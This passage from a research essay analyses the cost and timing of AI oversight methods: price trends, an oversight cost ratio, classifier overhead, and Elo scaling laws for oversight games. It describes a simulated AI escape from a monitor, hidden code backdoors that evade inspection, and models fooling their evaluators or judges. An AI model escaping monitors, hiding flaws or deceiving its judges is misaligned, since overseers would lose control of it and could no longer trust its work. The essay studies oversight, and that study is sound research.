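| Source | Period | What stays fixed | Cost a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level | To early 2025 | A score on science questions, priced per token | $2.50 |
| Epoch AI, all levels | To early 2025 | Scores on six benchmarks, priced per token | From 11 cents to $11 |
| Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, as cited by Zhu | Since 2023 | A level of performance, priced per task | About $8 |
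| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A benchmark score, priced per benchmark run | $10 to $20 |
| Zhu, main index | January 2025 to July 2026 | Estimated capability, priced per token | $60 |
| Zhu, following individual models | January 2025 to July 2026 | The model itself, priced per token | $93 |

The last two rows differ because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, so an index that follows individual models misses most of the improvement.

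Part of the remaining disagreement comes from which models each study counts. Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest models that reach a given score, while Zhu's main index also includes expensive ones. But even when Zhu counted only the cheapest models, prices fell more slowly than in the other studies, so the later period and the choice of capability levels probably matter too. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

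The estimates themselves are also uncertain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, Gundlach and colleagues' best estimate is a 4.7-fold annual fall, but their 90% interval runs from a modest rise to a 32-fold fall. Zhu's 95% interval runs from an annual fall of about 10% to one of 59%. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that may have leaked into models' training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated annual fall shrank from about 40% to around 30%.

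Zhu's index also fell unevenly. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. It ends before the price cuts that Fortune (2026) reported in September, including an 80% cut for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Fortune also describes customers switching to cheaper, simpler models, which lowers their spending but not the price of the same quality.

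For oversight, the price of a completed task would be more useful than the price of a token. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, included a result on the price per task, but the November revision withdrew it. The data included only one measurement of each model's token use per task, taken in summer 2026, and Zhu had to apply it to all the earlier months. The revised estimates range from a substantial fall in the price per task to a substantial rise, and all are consistent with no change.

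### A price for oversight itself

None of these series measures the price of a unit of oversight, such as finding 90% of the serious errors in a program with few false alarms. Answering science questions is a different skill from judging someone else's answers. The series therefore don't meet the strict definition of a falling cost curve, however steeply they fall.

A definition from METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, shows a further limit. METR describes the measure behind many price trends as the least spending a model needs to reach a chosen score:

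$$x = s^{-1}(\bar{s})$$

Here $s$ is the score as a function of spending and $\bar{s}$ is the chosen score. If the model can't reach that score with any amount of spending, $x$ has no finite value. Similarly, when no available judge can detect a certain kind of error, detecting it has no price yet, so a cost curve for oversight can begin only once a judge can detect that error.

### The cost of keeping up

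Gundlach and colleagues also found that running the best model of the day on their three benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. This can happen even while inference prices fall. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, but the next improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times more than before. They think training costs may rise in a similar way, because reinforcement learning requires huge numbers of attempts at increasingly complex tasks.

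The price trend for a judge depends on how good it needs to be. On their figures, a judge that only has to match last year's best model becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper in a year, while one that has to match the best current model could become several times more expensive. The hope behind debate and recursive reward modeling is that the first kind will be good enough. If the overseer gap must not widen, the developer has to pay for the second.

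Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the rising cost of inference will last. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he asks whether costs are growing along with the length of the tasks agents can complete. A developer can spread the cost of training over many users but has to pay for inference on every use. Epoch AI replied that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

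Two posts from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also suggest that the problem is smaller than it looks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may use more compute because it is doing larger tasks, which would take a person longer too. In the other, Redwood capped AI spending at between 1/4 and 1/32 of what a person would cost for the same task, and found that progress was about as fast as without the caps.

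Gundlach and colleagues' results are less reassuring for science questions, where progress was only about half as fast when they held cost fixed. Holding cost fixed made much less difference for mathematics and software. Neither group measured the cost of checking the work.

### The oversight cost ratio

A developer deciding whether to use an oversight method will probably care less about the price of a verdict than about how much it adds to the cost of the work. The oversight cost ratio expresses this:

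$$R = \frac{\text{cost of overseeing an output}}{\text{cost of producing it}} = \frac{k \, p_J \, T_J}{p_P \, T_P}$$

Here $T_J$ is the number of tokens the judge reads and writes for each check, $k$ is the number of checks, and $T_P$ is the number of tokens the policy uses to produce the output. The average prices per token are $p_J$ for the judge and $p_P$ for the policy. If both prices fall tenfold, $R$ stays the same.

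An agent that works in many steps rereads its earlier work at each one, and providers charge less for this repeated text, called cached input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down a real coding agent's token use and cost at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. When the agent did little reasoning, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost. New input was 6.6% of the tokens and 20% of the cost, while the agent's own writing was 3.6% of the tokens and 54% of the cost.

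A judge needs to read at most the new input and the agent's writing, about 10% of the tokens, because it doesn't have to repeat the agent's rereading. At the same prices, reading them once would cost about 30% of what the agent's work cost, not counting anything the judge writes. The figure drops to 22% with the agent's reasoning at its maximum setting, because the agent then spends more of its budget on rereading.

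Eight full-price readings would bring $R$ to about 2.4 in the low-reasoning case, so checking the work would cost more than twice as much as doing it. If the seven repeat readings qualified for the cached rate, which is a tenth of the normal price here, $R$ would be about 0.5. The developer's choice of protocol therefore greatly affects $R$ even when prices don't change.

When the overseers are human, falling model prices raise the ratio of reading cost to production cost. If the million-token record came from a run with this mix of tokens, producing it would have cost about $6.60. Paying a person $2,500 to read it costs almost 400 times as much, and the ratio would rise to almost 800 if model prices halved and wages stayed the same. This may partly explain why the software company that He and colleagues studied came to review a smaller share of its code changes.

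Redwood Research separates two reasons for rising computing use, and they affect $R$ differently. A larger task usually leaves a longer record, so the judge has more to read. If the policy only reasons longer before giving the same answer, a judge that sees just the answer does no extra work, and $R$ falls. $R$ rises again if the judge has to read the reasoning, or has to reason longer itself because the policy has become harder to catch.

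The total cost of oversight can grow quickly even if $R$ stays constant. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. At a constant $R$, spending on oversight would have to double every month too. This pace can't last long, because a year of it would multiply spending by about 4,000, but human reviewers couldn't keep up with even a few months of it.

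### A measured decline

Anthropic has published figures that resemble an oversight cost ratio. Its Constitutional Classifiers are models that screen conversations with Claude for dangerous content. The first version, from 2025, added 23.7% to computing costs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 version adds about 1%.

The drop came from checking most conversations less thoroughly, not from cheaper computing, which would have made Claude and the classifiers cheaper alike. A probe reads activations that Claude has already computed, at almost no extra cost, and only the exchanges it flags go to a more expensive classifier. Anthropic had earlier estimated that using the small Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen every input to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet would add about 25% to inference costs. If a probe sent only 4% of exchanges to such a filter, the added cost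 would be about 1%.

Two published figures are too few to meet the strict definition of a falling cost curve. They also may not be fully comparable, since Anthropic's 1% is for traffic to one model, Claude Opus 4.0. The method also depends on most traffic being harmless. In training, every output needs a reward, so a developer could give easy cases to a cheaper judge but couldn't leave them unjudged. The policy would then learn from the cheaper judge's mistakes.

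### How well cost curves predict

Cost curves have a fairly good record in other fields. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies, using only cost data up to a given year to predict later costs. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production doubles, did best. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed share each year, was close behind. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, typically grew by 2.5% for each additional year forecast.

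Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a steady trend with random changes every year, and checked this against 53 technologies. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead is:

$$\sigma = K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

Here $K$ is the typical size of the random yearly change and $m$ is the number of years of data. The first term under the square root comes from random changes in future years, and the second from not knowing the true trend.

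If a hypothetical technology has $K = 0.3$, its cost typically ends the year up to 35% above or below the trend. A five-year forecast based on 20 years of data will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.1. With three years of data, which is closer to what is available for AI prices, the factor is about 3.

That error is small compared with the disagreement over which trend to extend. Over five years, prices would fall 13-fold at Zhu's rate of 40% a year, but 100,000-fold at a tenfold annual fall, the top of Gundlach and colleagues' range. Zhu warns that a rate fitted to so few months "supports no forecast of later ones". The technologies in these historical studies may also be more predictable than a new oversight method, because technologies that fail early seldom leave long price records.

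Hardware is a steadier guide, but it improves more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, a rate that would multiply it about sevenfold in five years. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a larger share of the fall in AI prices to better algorithms, which they estimate contribute about a threefold reduction each year, and some of the rest to competition.

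### Which methods cost held back

Cost clearly held back direct human feedback and cryptographic proofs. In both cases the first big savings came from new techniques, so extrapolating from the price of labour or computing would not have predicted them.

RLHF for language models, Constitutional AI and debate were held back mainly by the lack of good enough models. Cost has limited the evidence on debate more than it has limited the method itself, since Arcadia Alignment's selection test was too expensive to run on many problems.

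Amplification and ELK lacked ideas that even free computing wouldn't have supplied. Cheaper training might give sparse autoencoders a more complete dictionary, but it wouldn't by itself close their gap with linear probes. MONA's main drawback is the loss of useful behaviour that an overseer fails to approve, which no index of AI prices measures.

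## Forecasting when a prerequisite capability will arrive

RLHF for language models, Constitutional AI and debate all needed better models more than lower prices. Predicting when a method like these will become usable requires predicting when models will acquire a particular ability. How hard that is depends on whether the prerequisite is absolute or relative.

An absolute prerequisite is a fixed level of ability, such as being able to follow an argument in plain language. A relative prerequisite depends on how models compare. For example, the judge may need to be good enough to evaluate a particular policy. General progress in AI tends to meet absolute prerequisites eventually, but it may leave a relative one unmet indefinitely because the policy improves along with the judge.

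A judge can become too weak for the policy it oversees within a single training run. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, the judge without a critic was good enough at first, but not by the end. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, which is also a relative condition.

### Elo ratings for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this kind of relationship with Elo ratings. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, typically the weaker model, and a model they call Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model has one rating as Guard, $E_G$, and another as Houdini, $E_H$. The chance that the Guard wins is:

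$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

If Houdini's rating is 200 points higher, the Guard should win about 24% of games. With a 400-point difference, it should win about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different models. They expected skill at the game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements don't help. Above that level, skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability. Eventually the model plays as well as anyone can, and further gains in general ability make no difference.

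They tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the three stages, though some of the weaker models didn't fit this pattern well.

The lower threshold is an absolute prerequisite. Once both models are past it, what matters is how steeply each rating rises. Suppose Houdini starts with a lead of $d$ points in the game, and both models then gain $g$ points of general ability. If each general point adds $m_H$ points to Houdini's rating and $m_G$ to the Guard's, the formula becomes:

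$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{[d + (m_H - m_G)\,g]/400}}$$

If the two slopes are equal, the same general gains for both players leave the Guard's chance of winning unchanged. Suppose the players start level and both gain 400 general points, but each point adds 1 point to Houdini's score in the game and only 0.5 to the Guard's. Houdini leads by 200, and the Guard's chance of winning drops from 50% to 24%. With the slopes reversed, it would rise to 76%. A forecaster who knows only how fast AI is improving can't tell which of these will happen.

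### Four games

Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes in four games, using up to 14 models. Two of the games, Mafia and Wargames, are role-play. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the events. In both games, general ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis.

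In their version of debate, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge played the Guard. Better judges scored higher, while the debaters' rating stayed flat. The flat rating is less encouraging than it sounds, because the researchers say they expected it. The debaters oppose each other, so when both improve, the honest side gets stronger too. On one of the four sets of questions, better judges scored barely higher.

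The fourth game, Backdoor Code, looks worst for oversight. Houdini had to hide a flaw in a competition-level program so that the program still passed its tests but gave a wrong answer on one chosen input. The Guard then inspected the code. Houdini's rating rose steeply with general ability, while the Guard's hardly rose.

The steep slope is less alarming given how the backdoors differed. Stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. The slope therefore mostly reflects programming skill, which is closer to an absolute prerequisite for attacking. Once nearly every model can write a working backdoor, that source of improvement will run out, and the slope might flatten.

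### Using each model to oversee the next

A wide gap between Guard and Houdini might be easier to cross in steps. In what Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Recursive reward modeling has the same structure.

Suppose the first Guard has a game rating of 0. The final Houdini is 800 points better in general ability and has a game rating of 400, so the Guard would beat it only 9% of the time. If both slopes are 1, a model halfway between them in general ability has a game rating of 0 as Houdini and 400 as Guard. Adding this model as an intermediate step creates two even contests, and the chance of winning both is 25%. With four steps, the Guard wins each contest about 76% of the time and all four about 33% of the time. A fifth step would slightly lower the overall chance,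 because the risk of losing an extra contest outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

The researchers did the same calculation with the slopes from their games, choosing the best number of steps for a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Rating that rises faster with general ability | Predicted chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard's | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guard's | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini's | 10.0% |
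| Wargames | Guard's | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing, while a player acting at random would almost never win the other games. The table therefore doesn't show that debate is about five times as good as the alternatives.

All four figures are also extrapolations from the fitted lines, because no two models in the study were 400 points apart. Their Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a difference of 274 points. The calculation also assumes that neither player reaches a ceiling.

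Engels and colleagues give further reasons for caution. They tested only single steps, and in a real chain a mistake at one step could make a mistake at the next more likely. They told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be. A simulated escape is also very different from a real one, and two capable debaters might cooperate to fool the judge instead of arguing. The general ratings may partly measure how much people like a model's answers.

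The slopes are still the right thing to measure, and a developer could estimate them for its own judge and policy. The framework also suggests looking for new oversight methods in which the game favours the Guard from the start and general ability helps the Guard more than Houdini. But it doesn't give a date, because a relative prerequisite has no fixed level for a trend to reach, and a developer can change the gap at any time by paying for a better judge.

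### A prediction about debate

Few researchers have put dates on oversight methods, but Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, did so in an online forum discussion of Open Philanthropy's early 2025 call for AI safety research proposals. He agreed that debate "doesn't work yet", but gave better than even odds of decent results with language models by the end of 2025, possibly in a toy setting. He saw model capability as a key bottleneck and perhaps the only one. As a precedent, he pointed to reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, which he thought insufficient model capability had also held back until about 2024.

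Google DeepMind published the first clear success, a training run, in August 2026, eight months after Shah's deadline. Some of that delay may be the time it took to write and release the paper. The experiment may be considerably older than the paper, because it used Gemini 2.5 models and Elasky and colleagues had already reported debates with Gemini 3.1 Pro by June. If the team had its results by December 2025, Shah was right about the research and wrong only about when it would be published. He also gave only better than even odds, so a single late result is weak evidence about his judgement.

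Shah's diagnosis fits the evidence fairly well. Guan and Hou's small models never learned to debate, while Google DeepMind's much more capable ones did, though the two groups also used different protocols. But capability wasn't the only obstacle, since the DeepMind run also needed a limit on criticisms and a lower learning rate. Shah had expected this kind of trouble too, writing that debate would involve "lots of fiddly design decisions" and would be slow and expensive to refine because several agents learn at once.

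Another, more sceptical commenter guessed that by the time companies wanted methods like debate or MONA for real products, research on toy problems and mathematics would be useless to them. If debate improved the quality of feedback, he argued, people trying to make models more useful would notice and adopt it anyway. He thought they would do better to design supervision for their own tasks than to study papers about simpler ones. He had little confidence in this view and later added that he had been at least somewhat wrong.

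Shah, in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, argues for practicing a method before it is needed. A developer who first tries MONA after problems have appeared will probably do it badly, and may conclude that the method doesn't work. Earlier practice, especially at providing good approval, would make that attempt go much better.

The disagreement is unresolved because debate's clearest success is in mathematics. A good test would be whether the fixes that worked there, such as the limit on criticisms, also work on tasks without definite answers. If developers have to find new fixes for each new task, the sceptic will be mostly right.

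### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which, according to Engels and colleagues, would help evaluate and oversee more capable models. A company may set a target it expects to miss, so a goal isn't quite a forecast. This goal is also hard to score, because people could disagree about whether the problems had been solved.

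Jan Leike explained the reasoning behind this approach in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argues that people can do without a permanent solution if they have an AI system that is good enough at alignment research to speed up their progress, and if they can check its work. He concedes that recursive reward modeling won't scale indefinitely, but thinks it only has to scale far enough to supervise the AI's alignment research.

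This plan in effect makes the prerequisite absolute rather than relative, because overseers have to keep up only with a model that can do useful research, not with every future model. That makes success easier to forecast, but perhaps only for one generation of models. Leike writes that the automated researcher's most urgent job would be to make its successor more aligned than itself, and somebody would then have to oversee that successor.

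The plan also assumes that research is easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike's evidence includes an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where separate committees reviewed the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Even so, the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

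That figure is less impressive than it looks because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. Leike gives stronger evidence for the best papers, where committees agreed on acceptance 94% of the time. But agreement doesn't show that the committees were right, and the people who wrote those papers mostly weren't trying to hide fatal flaws. Leike also asks whether checking code is still easier than writing it when the reviewer can't safely run the code. If it isn't, rewriting the code might be quicker than finding a hidden flaw.

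One reader replied that alignment progress might always lag behind capabilities progress, even with help from AI systems. If so, developers would eventually build a system too powerful for their alignment methods. This objection is about relative speed, so predicting when models will be able to do alignment research doesn't answer it.

Leike made other predictions without dates, which makes them hard to prove wrong. He expected language models to "at some point" become better than people at any task in their own work that involves only a limited amount of text. He also expected models to learn at some point to fool the people who evaluate them. The policies that fooled AI judges in 2026 are a similar case.

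### Making a forecast that can fail

Shah criticised a different kind of vague deadline in a discussion of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A forecaster had given probabilities for eight things that SAEs might achieve, and planned to check them against the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Shah pointed out that if his team got good results on any one of the eight, it would probably publish a paper about that one alone. The team might also publish negative results, or a paper on something else. The outcome would therefore depend on what researchers decided to put in a paper, so he recommended specific dates instead.

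His own forecast about debate had a date, but he didn't define "decent results" or specify whether they had to be public by the deadline. He could have predicted, more strictly, that by 31 December 2025 a public paper would report a model trained through debate that beat one trained on the judge's verdicts alone, on questions whose answers the judge never saw. That forecast would have failed, and checking it wouldn't have required guessing when the experiment took place.

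### Too early or too late?

Forecasts about AI capabilities have tended to be too cautious. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Extending past trends could lead to the same mistake. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. According to its figures from January 2026, this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The length grows about threefold a year at the slower rate and about 17-fold at the faster rate. Epoch AI also found that progress on its index of capabilities sped up in 2024.

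The record for oversight methods is much thinner:

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walfish and Blumberg: real applications of cryptographic proofs of computation | 2015 | Within a few years | Zcash launched in 2016 |
| Christiano: a 25% chance of major progress on ELK | End of 2021 | End of 2022 | No solution |
| OpenAI: main problems of aligning much smarter AI solved | July 2023 | July 2027 | Not yet due |
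| Shah: better than even odds of decent results from debate | Early 2025 | End of 2025 | First clear success published in August 2026 |
| Christiano: a good chance of learning whether ARC's approach will fail, if it is going to | 2026 | Within 6 to 12 months | Not yet due |

Only three of these forecasts have come due. One was right, one gave low odds to something that didn't happen, and one was either right or a few months too early. Three forecasts are far too few to establish a general bias. People who publish forecasts about a method often work on it themselves, which may make them optimistic, but Leike's early doubts about learning from human preferences were too pessimistic.

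Capabilities have arrived ahead of schedule, but there is still no sign that oversight methods have. If capability had been debate's only bottleneck, faster progress than experts expected should have brought results early, but debate's results came on time at best. This may be because the design problems took time to solve however good the models were, or because Shah, who works at an AI company, already expected faster progress than the typical expert did.

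Faster capability progress brings the date closer for a method with an absolute prerequisite, but it can push the date back for a method with a relative one. It would therefore be a mistake to move every oversight forecast forward because capability forecasts were too slow. Suppose the length of task that a policy can complete doubles every four months, while the length that a judge can reliably check doubles every six. If the two lengths start equal, after one year the policy will complete tasks twice as long as the judge can check, and after two years, four times as long. If both improved twice as fast, the fourfold gap would open in one year instead of two.
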